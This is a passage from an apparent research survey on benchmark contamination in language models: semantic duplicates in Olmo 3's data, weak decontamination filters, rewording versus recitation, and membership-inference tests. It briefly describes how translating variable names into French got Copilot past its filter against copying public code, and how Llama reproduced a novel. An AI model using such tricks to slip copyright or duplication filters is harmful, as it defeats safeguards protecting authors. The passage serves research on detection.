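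### Why no similarity score is high enough

Counting every passage above some cosine value as a duplicate wouldn't reliably replace the judge, though it would be much less work. Several kinds of resemblance raise the cosine. A paragraph on how icebergs drift shares the stock sentence's topic. The explanation of floating ice from water pressure shares its topic and conclusion but uses different reasoning. Only the rewording and the German version share its reasoning as well. The score combines all of these resemblances into one number, so a passage with the same topic and similar vocabulary can score higher than one with the same reasoning in unfamiliar terms.

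In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared test problems with training data from Olmo 3. They had a language model judge whether 128,408 pairs from among the closest matches were duplicates. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85 per cent above 0.8.

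A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore let in between 15 and 40 false matches per hundred and miss every duplicate that scored lower. A cutoff of 0.5 would catch many of those duplicates but also let in many more false matches. The right cutoff also depends on the embedding model and the kind of text, so one that works for programming problems may not work for physics explanations.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing cutoffs with a small, openly released model that judges whether two texts are duplicates. They trained two prototypes, which agreed with held-out labels 95 to 97 per cent of the time. However, the larger judge produced those labels, so the figures measure how often the prototypes agree with it, not how often they are right.

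### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many test problems have semantic duplicates in a real training corpus. They searched a random 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text. They also searched all of the post-training data for the Instruct version, which included 2 million example prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 problems for reinforcement learning. Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight H100 graphics processors.

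They looked for duplicates of four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners.
- CodeForces contains harder problems from programming competitions.
- MuSR contains long stories that require reasoning; the study used its murder mysteries.
- ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house.

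For each programming problem, they took either the top 100 passages or a random 100 from the closest 0.1 per cent of each training dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each passage duplicated the problem, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro to check the pairs that Flash marked as duplicates.

Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its top 100 matches, as did 75.9 per cent of the CodeForces problems. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The team found no duplicates of the murder mysteries, whose closest matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. The reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic puzzles, a problem Ai2 has since corrected.

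To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge correctly identified at least 96 per cent of the pairs that stated the same problem. It did worse when the training text posed a more general problem that included the test problem, missing 30.4 per cent of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 per cent for MBPP. It wrongly marked at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

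Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their totals are lower bounds, since the judge missed duplicates and they searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining text. But false matches could make the totals too high, and even a low error rate matters when a single hit is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If a judge wrongly accepted 1 per cent of pairs, independently, 63 per cent of problems with no duplicates would still get at least one hit among 100 candidates. The judge made no mistakes on the 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in the check, but 23 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. The second judge should have removed many false matches. The MBPP result is safer because about 40 per cent of the sampled close matches were duplicates, far more than errors could explain.

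The study counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem. For CodeForces and MBPP, the final check was whether the text gave significant insight into a major part of the solution. By that standard, the stock sentence about ice might count as a duplicate of the gallium version. The 76 per cent figure therefore includes problems whose main idea was in the training data even though their solution was not.

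The judge's instructions for MBPP were to "Focus on the TASK, not the solution", so it could match problems whose solutions differ. In one of the study's examples, the exercise is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through it in a loop, while the matching training document defines a function that calls itself on every inner list. Both produce the same result by different steps, so a model that reproduced the training document would not be reproducing the benchmark's solution. A search for recited explanations would need a judge that compared the chain of reasons.

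### What developers' filters catch

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data (decontamination). Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table gives the share of pairs each filter removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: any shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
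| GPT-3: any shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at J ≥ 0.8, plus shared 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at cosine ≥ 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
| All of them together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

So a developer can truthfully report that it decontaminated its data while leaving in nearly all duplicates of this kind. The low score for code embeddings shows that comparing meanings doesn't help much if the cutoff is too strict.

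These percentages may be lower than the filters would achieve on raw text. Ai2 had already decontaminated Olmo 3's data, so some of the easily detected copies were probably gone before the search began. The filters were also meant only to remove copies of test questions. A filter that removed every text containing the main idea of a test problem would also remove a good deal of ordinary teaching material.

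### What training on duplicates does

Finding a duplicate doesn't show that it helped the model. To test whether duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 Instruct extra training on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model had only memorised answers, it should have improved only on the half it trained on.

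They duplicated each murder mystery by having a language model write a new story from the original's underlying logic, which the benchmark's makers had published. The new story had the same clues leading to the same culprit. For MBPP, they used reworded tasks with different Python solutions. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote step-by-step answers for the model to learn from.

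The experiment had two controls. In one, the model trained on passages that were close to the test questions in embedding space but not duplicates of them. In the other, the researchers tested the trained models on a related benchmark to see whether they had improved more generally. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the half whose duplicates the model trained on.

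| Training | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar passages that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Related benchmark, before and after semantic duplicates | 28.3, 29.3 | 50.1, 49.3 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The ZebraLogic figures for semantic duplicates are for simple paraphrases. Combining all three kinds of change lowered accuracy to about 28 per cent.

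The model improved by about 20 points on both halves of the murder mysteries, whether it had trained on exact copies or new stories. It can't have been recalling solutions to the untouched half, so it must have learned something about how these mysteries work. Claude's worked answers probably contributed, since a better teacher model led to larger gains. Scores on a related detective benchmark stayed flat. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model gets better at one benchmark's questions but not at similar questions elsewhere. The evidence that it didn't improve elsewhere is weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective benchmark both before and after training. The MBPP gains did carry over to a related programming benchmark, where scores rose by almost 12 points.

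The source of an explanation is harder to find when the model could have learned it from many similar texts. A corpus might contain no duplicate of a particular mystery but hundreds of mysteries with the same plot structure, and the model could have learned to solve it from those. A search for duplicates would correctly find none, but it would miss the mysteries the model may have learned from.

The researchers also tested a share of duplicates closer to what they had found in real data, where they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. They trained base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, 500 of which they had replaced with duplicates of 125 mysteries, four for each. Compared with training on ordinary examples alone, this raised accuracy on the other 125 mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo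 3's gain came from a drop in the comparison model's accuracy, from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent, during the second half of training. The number of duplicates is realistic for each mystery but perhaps not for the benchmark as a whole, since murder mysteries made up 5 per cent of the 10,000 examples.

### Measuring novelty by meaning

Davydov and colleagues used embeddings to study how close a model's writing in general is to its pretraining data. They define the novelty of an output y as its cosine distance from the nearest document d in the corpus C, where φ is the embedding model:

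$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d \in C} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public pretraining data. They cut the data into passages of 512 tokens, used an embedding search to retrieve the 100 closest to each output, and reranked them with ColBERTv2. In over 700 cases, the reranking moved the search's second-place passage into first place.

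The raw similarity scores were hard to interpret because they varied systematically with the length and subject of the text, even for human-written passages that were not in the corpus. The team therefore divided each model's scores by the median score of comparable human writing. A calibrated score of 1 means that the model's text is as close to the corpus as human text typically is, and a higher score means that it is closer and so less novel.

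The human text for open-ended writing came from 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. When the models continued the first 1,000 tokens of these documents, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Their text was closer to the corpus when they wrote without a prompt, although for most models the similarity fell as the passages got longer. Among correct benchmark answers, solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the corpus than answers to general questions, presumably because a correct calculation can be written out in fewer ways. The larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to their training data than the smaller ones. Models tuned to follow instructions scored as more novel than their base models.

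That last result has a simpler explanation in at least some cases. The index covered only the pretraining data, so a sentence the model had learned during tuning would count as new. For example, when asked how many people were in its family, an instruction-tuned model replied that it was an AI without personal experiences, and the reply scored as highly novel, at 0.52. Davydov and colleagues note that such replies can come from behaviour explicitly taught during tuning.

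Meaningless answers are also a problem for this measure, because they are far from everything in the corpus. The researchers therefore kept only correct answers to the benchmark questions. Text generated without a prompt has no correct answer, so they read 50 texts from each of four SmolLM2 models and removed the incoherent ones, which were up to 16 per cent of a model's texts. The overall pattern stayed the same.

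The filter for correctness still let through some doubtful answers. For the question "What happens if you swallow gum?", the reference answer was that it passes through your digestive system. A base model's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned model's answer, that it can cause a blockage and is best avoided, scored 0.51. The benchmark's automatic scoring accepted both answers, although the more novel one is more misleading.

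Individual scores are unreliable in another way. Two SmolLM2 models solved a problem about a slow car by halving 60 to get 30 miles an hour and dividing 480 by 30 to get 16 hours. Their wording was almost identical, yet one scored 1.31 and the other 0.73, on opposite sides of the human baseline. Replacing the reference answers with other approved ones also changed the scores and reversed the order of two models. Davydov and colleagues present the method as a way to compare whole sets of outputs, and say it is not a tool for establishing where a text came from.

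### A test with known sources

Nobody knows how many duplicates a search of a real corpus has missed, so it is useful to test search methods on texts whose sources are known. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that did this. The organisers had four language models write fake scientific papers, each based on two to four real ones, and told the models to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks. Competitors had to find the source papers in a collection of 100,000.

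The best team, JLP, found 85.4 per cent of the sources in its top ten results and 96.3 per cent in its top 100. The organisers' own BM25 word search found 57.7 per cent in its top ten, and their embedding search found 44.5 per cent. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suggest that word search did so well because technical terms often stay the same even in heavily paraphrased text.

JLP combined the two approaches and searched for each sentence of the fake paper separately. Single sentences worked better than any longer passage the team tried, probably because a sentence is more likely to draw on just one source. Reranking was less dependable. Another team, ENGsTF, found 64.8 per cent of sources without a reranker, 56.5 per cent when it relied on one, and 67.1 per cent when it blended the two sets of scores.

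The main test was easier than it might have been because the organisers kept only 200 of the 898 usable papers they had generated, favouring those that still had recoverable traces of their sources. They also made a one-shot set without this selection, in which one model read three papers and wrote a new one in a single step. After publishing their results, they found invalid papers in the one-shot set and issued a corrected version with 543 papers. JLP has no result on this set because only teams that had submitted their code could take part. The table compares some of the other systems on both sets, using the corrected figures. The mean reciprocal rank is 1 if a correct source always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct source always comes second.

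| System | Selected set: sources in top 10 | Selected set: mean reciprocal rank | One-shot set: sources in top 10 | One-shot set: mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FosuAI, words only | 63.0% | 0.935 | 77.5% | 0.774 |
| ENGsTF, words and embeddings | 61.2% | 0.876 | 77.4% | 0.767 |
| Organisers' word search | 57.7% | 0.832 | 55.0% | 0.570 |
| Organisers' embedding search | 44.5% | 0.699 | 53.3% | 0.558 |

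The one-shot set was harder in that the first correct source tended to appear further down the list, and there were more papers on which every system failed. Yet most systems found a larger share of the sources in their top ten. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think the set contains a wider mix of easy and hard cases because the model could ignore some sources and invent material. They question whether a paper with no traceable material from its sources is still plagiarism. The same doubt applies to explanations, since a model can be trained on a text without using it in its explanation.

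Finding the source of a short explanation in a training corpus is probably much harder than this. The fake papers were long and full of technical terms, while the rewording of the ice explanation has 37 words, nearly all common. OLMo 2's training data also contains 32,000 times as many documents as the competition's collection, so many more unrelated passages could push the source out of the top ten results.

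### Combining exact search with a judge

Word search is good at narrowing down a large corpus, and a language model can then read the results. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *WinoWhat* to check for copies of WinoGrande, a benchmark in which a model chooses the right word for a blank in a sentence. For each of 1,267 sentences, they used infini-gram to find the longest n-gram that also occurs in the corpus. They then extracted 100 tokens of text around each occurrence and asked OpenAI's o1 whether the whole sentence was there. This catches copies that an exact search would miss because of an added line break or other small difference.

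Gevers and colleagues found 22 of the sentences in RedPajama, all in academic papers, and none in the Pile. But they acknowledge that the method can miss rephrasings. The judge reads only documents that the search finds, and the search skipped any n-gram with more than 100 occurrences. For the ice explanation, the method would easily find the version without "liquid", which shares its first 18 words with the stock sentence. The search could probably match the reworded version only on common phrases, which it would skip. Asking the judge to look for the same reasons instead of the whole sentence would help with explanations that keep at least one distinctive phrase.

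Gevers and colleagues also rewrote the WinoGrande sentences to see whether models could still solve them. Every model did worse, but this does not necessarily mean that they had memorised the originals. The largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 63 to 52 per cent, close to guessing, even though the search had found none of the sentences in its training data. The rewriting also moved the blank to the end of each sentence, which required a different way of scoring the answers, so the team could not tell how much of the drop came from the new wording.

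## Why new wording does not show that an explanation was constructed

An exact search that finds none of a model's sentences in its training data does not show that the model constructed the explanation. The search would also find no matches if the model had only stored explanations and reworded them.

### How a recited explanation gets new words

Language models vary their wording even when no one asks them to. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9 in a 40-token answer. The model will pick the most likely token all 40 times in only 1.5 per cent of its answers, but it will do so throughout a given run of ten tokens in 35 per cent of them. Random picking therefore breaks up long matches much more often than short ones.

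The wording changes further when a user asks for a simpler version, a German one, or a derivation with different letters for the variables. The reasons can still stay the same, as in the rewording and the German version of the ice explanation. The model may also not have memorised the original wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn the facts in a document without memorising any of its text verbatim.

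All of these changes produce n-grams that the corpus doesn't contain, so we should expect new n-grams both from a model that constructs explanations and from one that rewords stored ones. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) predicts that models trained on scientific papers will restate their ideas and proofs, often in new words, without attribution. This prediction doesn't establish how often that happens.

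### The argument as a likelihood ratio

Let C mean that the model constructed an explanation, R that it recited it, and N that a search finds no long verbatim match. Bayes' rule gives the odds on construction after the search:

$$\frac{P(C \mid N)}{P(R \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid C)}{P(N \mid R)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

The first fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how often constructed and recited explanations have new wording. With a ratio of 10, new wording would be good evidence that an explanation was constructed, and with a ratio of 1, it would be no evidence either way.

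Suppose 95 per cent of constructed explanations have new wording, and that before the search we thought construction and recitation equally likely. The result then depends on how often recited explanations have new wording. These figures are only illustrations:

| Recited explanations with new wording | Likelihood ratio | Probability of construction after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
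| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 50% |

New wording would be strong evidence that a model constructed an explanation if models nearly always recited word for word. But if they usually reword what they recite, new wording is about as likely under recitation as under construction, so it is very weak evidence for either. It therefore doesn't weaken any other good reasons to think the model constructed the explanation.

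### Research proposals with new vocabulary

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, looked for borrowed ideas in 50 research documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, as proposals on 12 topics in language technology. Four were sample proposals from an earlier study by Si and colleagues, in which experts had rated model-written proposals as more novel than human ones. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

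Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts the opposite task, telling them to presume plagiarism and find the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. The experts gave 18 documents (36 per cent) a 4 or 5. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these (24 per cent of all the documents), including two of Si's four samples.

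One of those samples was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". Lin and colleagues had already published the method in 2023, but they called the same component a "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard term for a table of link strengths in a network. The other parts of the two methods also matched one to one. A search for "resonance graph" would not have led to Lin's paper.

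Software did worse than the experts. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, did not find the source of any of the 12 confirmed documents, and the academic search system OpenScholar found the source of one. For a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals and asked two models to detect the plagiarism. The table gives the percentage they detected.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
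|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| A search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| Only its own memory | 1.3 | 32.7 |

Turnitin and OpenScholar detected none of the 36 proposals the researchers tested them on. The models could usually recognise a disguised paper when given its source, so the main difficulty was finding the source. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so these figures don't show how often the models would wrongly flag an original one as plagiarised.

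The 24 per cent figure may be too high, because experts who presume plagiarism may see it too readily. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The study included no human-written proposals, so it can't show that models borrow more than people do.

The proposals' content may have come from the prompt rather than from training. The system first retrieved related papers and gave them to the model, which could have reworded them. The study is therefore good evidence that models can reword a borrowed chain of steps so that the borrowing is hard to see, but weaker evidence that they do this with texts from their training data. Testing for that would require knowing what the model was trained on.

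### Blocking exact copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) prevented a model from copying common passages exactly and checked whether it still produced near-copies. Before the model adds a token, their method, MemFree, checks whether that token would complete a 10-gram on a list taken from the training data. If so, MemFree rules out the token and the model picks another.

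The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile. The list contained every 10-gram that occurred at least ten times. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared the next 50 tokens it wrote with the real continuation, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. MemFree made the continuations less similar overall, but the average score stayed around 0.6, and some continuations were still close copies. MemFree might change only one token in every ten or so, for example by replacing "and" with "&". Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers.

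Near-copies were also common without MemFree. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorised continuations when they counted any with a BLEU score above 0.75 as when they counted only exact copies. An exact search would therefore have treated up to about half of the memorised continuations as new, even though the prompts were exact training text. The researchers chose the threshold by reading examples, and warn that it may count too many cases or too few.

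They also tested Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. When they gave it the start of a famous function from the game Quake, which quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, Copilot correctly stopped. When they translated the variable names into French ("number" became "nombre"), it wrote the rest of the calculation with the French names.

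If a filter blocks every 10-gram in the training corpus, all the model's answers will consist of new 10-grams, whether it recited or constructed them. New wording is then not evidence of construction, because it is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of 1).

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model whose internal workings were adjusted to reduce copying. A mild adjustment reduced exact copying, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original without being exact rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. Some of that increase may have come from exact copies becoming near-copies, which the measure counts. A stronger adjustment reduced both kinds of overlap. The paper cautions that closeness in meaning does not prove that content leaked from training.

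An exact search can also miss a copy because editions differ. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes getting Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The output matched a British copy of the book at 99.2 per cent, and most of the differences were formatting or American spellings. The model may have trained on an American edition as well.

Near-copies like these are still easy to find with a search that allows inexact matches, such as the near-duplicate methods in the previous section. Translation and retelling change far more of the words.

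### Learning the answers in another language

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on test questions and answers translated into seven languages, then tested them on the English originals. The tests were MMLU, which covers general and specialist knowledge; ARC Challenge, which covers science; and MathQA, which has mathematical word problems. The table shows LLaMA3-8B's percentage accuracy on the English tests.

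| Language of the extra training | MMLU | ARC Challenge | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| French | 79.2 | 74.9 | 95.1 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The model's benchmark scores mostly rose sharply, although Korean training lowered its score on ARC Challenge. Checks for memorised English text missed the translated training almost entirely. One check gives the model a question and measures how much of the answer options it can write out. On this check, using MMLU questions, LLaMA3-8B scored 10 per cent with no extra training and 73 per cent after English training, but only 2 per cent after Spanish training.

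Yao and colleagues detected the training on translated questions by replacing each wrong option with the correct answer to another question. This should make the test easier, because the wrong options are often irrelevant to the question. The original LLaMA3-8B improved from 64 to 90 per cent on MMLU. The version trained in Spanish fell from 81 to 63 per cent, presumably because it had learned several of the options as correct answers without connecting them to the right questions.

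The model was trained for 36 passes over the translated test questions, and real training data would rarely repeat an exam that often. Learning which option is correct also requires much less than learning why it is correct. The experiment shows that a model can learn content in another language and use it in English, with no English text in the training data to match, but it doesn't show that a model can do this with a whole chain of reasons.

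Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with four models and Arabic translations. All versions of each model trained on the same English questions, and some also trained on the Arabic test questions. Every model did better on the English MMLU test when its training included all the Arabic questions. Mistral's accuracy rose most, from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent, and Qwen's least, from 55.3 to 58.1. Gemma's rose from 22.0 to 28.4 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A detection method based on the models' token probabilities, which the next section covers, did no better than chance. Results were mixed on a second test, which supplied a passage containing the answer to each question.

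### Copying a plot without its sentences

A retelling can keep a story's events in order while changing nearly all its sentences, much as a reworded explanation can keep its reasons in order. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of retelling with novels. It cites a 1930 American court decision that held that copyright must cover more than the literal text, or else "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

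To test for literal copying, the researchers gave models 200 words from a novel and counted how often the next 50 words were nearly the same as the original. To test for copied plots, they gave models the start of a story based on an event from one of 118 novels and asked for an original story. A program then counted how many of about 19 main events from the novel, and how many of its characters' names, appeared in the model's story. A story counted as copying events if it included more than five of those events, and as copying characters if it included more than three of those names that were not in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases that counted as copying.

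| Model | Nearly exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

MemFree removed nearly all the literal copying but hardly affected the copying of events and characters. It may have had little to block in the stories, since the model was probably already telling the plots in its own words. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters, so checking only for exact text would have suggested that copying had declined.

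The percentages in different columns are not comparable because the tasks and thresholds differ. The event counts are also rough, since people who checked them found that about a third of the events the program had marked as present were not in the story.

Later commercial models show signs of the same behaviour. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the results of prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 to reproduce books. Generated text that did not closely match the book often repeated its plot elements, themes and characters' names. This observation came from a brief reading of the outputs, and the paper does not measure how often it happened.

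These experiments make it hard to defend the top row of the earlier illustration, where only 10 per cent of recited explanations have new wording, if the model can phrase its answer freely. However, none of them measures how often a model rewords an explanation it recites.

### When new wording fits the question

New wording is better evidence when it comes with reasons that fit unusual details of the question. Suppose someone freezes a steel bolt into 100 grams of ice and asks a model why the block floats in fresh water with a 5-gram bolt but sinks with a 15-gram bolt.

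The stock sentence about hydrogen bonds isn't enough to answer this. A good explanation might go as follows. The ice has a volume of about 109 cubic centimetres, so it can push aside 109 grams of water and carry about 9 grams more than its own weight. The bolt also pushes aside a little water, so the ice has to carry about 4.4 grams for the small bolt, which is within its limit, and 13.1 grams for the large one, which is too much.

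A stored text could fit these details only if its author had discussed nearly the same situation. Suppose 60 per cent of constructed answers would fit the details correctly, but only 5 per cent of recited ones. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises the probability that the answer was constructed from 50 per cent to 92 per cent. A correct answer made of familiar phrases would be almost as strong evidence of construction, because nearly all of the evidence comes from the fit.

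Details from the prompt are evidence that an explanation was constructed only if they affect the reasons it gives. Copilot's French variable names fitted an unusual feature of the prompt, but renaming a variable doesn't change the reasoning. Similarly, a model could mention "your 15-gram bolt" and then recite the stock sentence. One way to check is to change a detail, such as the bolt's weight, so that the answer should reverse, and see whether the reasons change correctly. Yao and colleagues did something similar when they changed the answer options.

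A model can fit an explanation to the details of a question and still recite the method. Textbooks contain many problems about floating objects that carry a load, and a model could follow the solution to one of them step by step with new numbers. In that case, it would have recited the general argument and constructed only the application to the bolt.

The French version of the Quake function in Ippolito and colleagues' example is a mixed case of this kind. It is named Q_sqrt instead of Q_rsqrt, and it multiplies the result by the original number at the end. This gives the square root, which matches the new name, instead of one divided by the square root. Copilot may have worked out this change or reproduced another programmer's version of the function.

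### Familiar wording can also be constructed

Familiar wording doesn't prove that an explanation was recited, either. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even. This proof probably appears in thousands of documents, but students who work it out for themselves will write almost the same line, perhaps with different letters.

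A match is therefore much weaker evidence of recitation for a short, standard explanation than for a long one, because it is more likely to be a coincidence. Suppose a search would find a match for 60 per cent of recited one-sentence explanations and 30 per cent of constructed ones. A match then favours recitation by only 2 to 1. For 200-word explanations, the figures might be 20 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2,000 to 1, even though the search would miss 80 per cent of the recited explanations.

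*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives examples of misleading overlap from tests of a multilingual model on its own training data. Code had high overlap scores partly because programming languages restrict what can come next. Several documents of about 75 words in German, Slovak and other languages also scored highly, although the model's text shared their topic without reproducing their wording. A later section covers models that complete a text word for word even though it never appeared in their training data.

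Shared content can be misleading too. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for reducing copying, notes that overlap in events usually isn't a problem for news articles, because the events are facts. A novelist chooses the events of a plot, so a story that repeats six of them probably draws on the novel. But two correct explanations of why ice floats will both mention its density, even if neither author has read the other.

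Familiar words can also express something readers consider original, as Saakyan and colleagues found with fiction. An explanation could likewise use only stock phrases but connect them in a new way, and a search that matches each phrase separately would miss the new connection.

A match on an arbitrary detail is better evidence of copying than a match on ordinary wording. The Quake function contains the constant 0x5f3759df, and slightly different constants work about as well. A programmer who worked out the method independently would be unlikely to choose the same one, so its presence suggests copying, even if the variable names are in another language. In one of Gupta and Pruthi's tests, GPT-4o disguised a paper about a training method, LongRecipe, by renaming the method "Contextual Horizons" and giving its main components new names. But it kept the claims that the method extends a model's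 context limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and reduces the computing resources needed by over 85 per cent. Claude used those numbers to identify the source.

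## Reading membership from the model's own probabilities

Many developers don't publish their training corpora, so researchers can't search them. Researchers can instead use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus. Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the text it learns from, so an unusually high probability may be a sign that the model trained on that text. Researchers call texts in the corpus members, and they usually call the tests attacks because many early ones were meant to show that models leak private data.

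### Five ways to score a text

The simplest score is the loss, the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens. For a text x of T tokens and a model M, it is

$$L(x;M) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_M(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

A stock sentence about ice ends with "less dense than liquid water". If each word is a token and a model gives the five words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.04 and 0.9, the loss is 0.86. Most of that comes from "liquid", which has a low probability because many writers would put "water" right after "than". A model that had trained on the sentence many times might give "liquid" a probability of 0.4, which would lower the loss to 0.40. The test labels a text a member if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

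Averaging over every token dilutes the difference, since "than" is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen the sentence. Shi and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed Min-K%, which averages only the k per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_t \in S_k} -\ln p_M(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Here S_k is the set of those tokens. With k = 20, the score for the five words is just the loss on "liquid", which falls from 3.22 to 0.92.

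Some texts are easy for any model to predict. To allow for this, a tester can subtract the loss under a second model, R, called the reference model:

$$L(x;M) - L(x;R)$$

If both models give the sentence a loss of 0.40, the difference is zero, and the low loss probably reflects how predictable the sentence is. If R's loss is instead 0.86, the difference is −0.46, and something specific to M makes the sentence easier to predict. Ideally, R would have trained on similar text but not on x. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found such a model hard to get because web corpora overlap so much. Most of the reference models they tried did poorly, and averaging over all of them didn't help. A cruder version of the idea divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict.

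The neighbour comparison needs no second model for the scoring. It makes n slightly altered copies of the text and subtracts their average loss:

$$L(x;M) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i;M)$$

Duan and colleagues had BERT, a small language model that fills in gaps, replace about 5 per cent of the tokens in each copy. If the tested model's loss is much lower on the original than on the copies, the test classifies the original as training data.

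All these scores use the model's probabilities, but the test in Hallinan, Jung and colleagues' *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses only the text a model writes. The tester gives the model the first half of a passage, asks it 50 or 100 times to write the rest, and measures how much of the real ending each attempt reproduces. This measure, called coverage, is the share of words in the real ending that lie inside a run of at least L words also found in the attempt. It is the reverse of Lu and colleagues' measure of new wording. Suppose the model gets the first ten words of the stock sentence and continues "open structure, which makes ice less dense than water". The real ending also has ten words, and six of them, "which makes ice less dense than", form a run that occurs in the attempt, so for L = 3 coverage is 60 per cent. The tester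 can take the highest coverage across all the attempts, because a model should rarely produce even one close copy of a text it never trained on.

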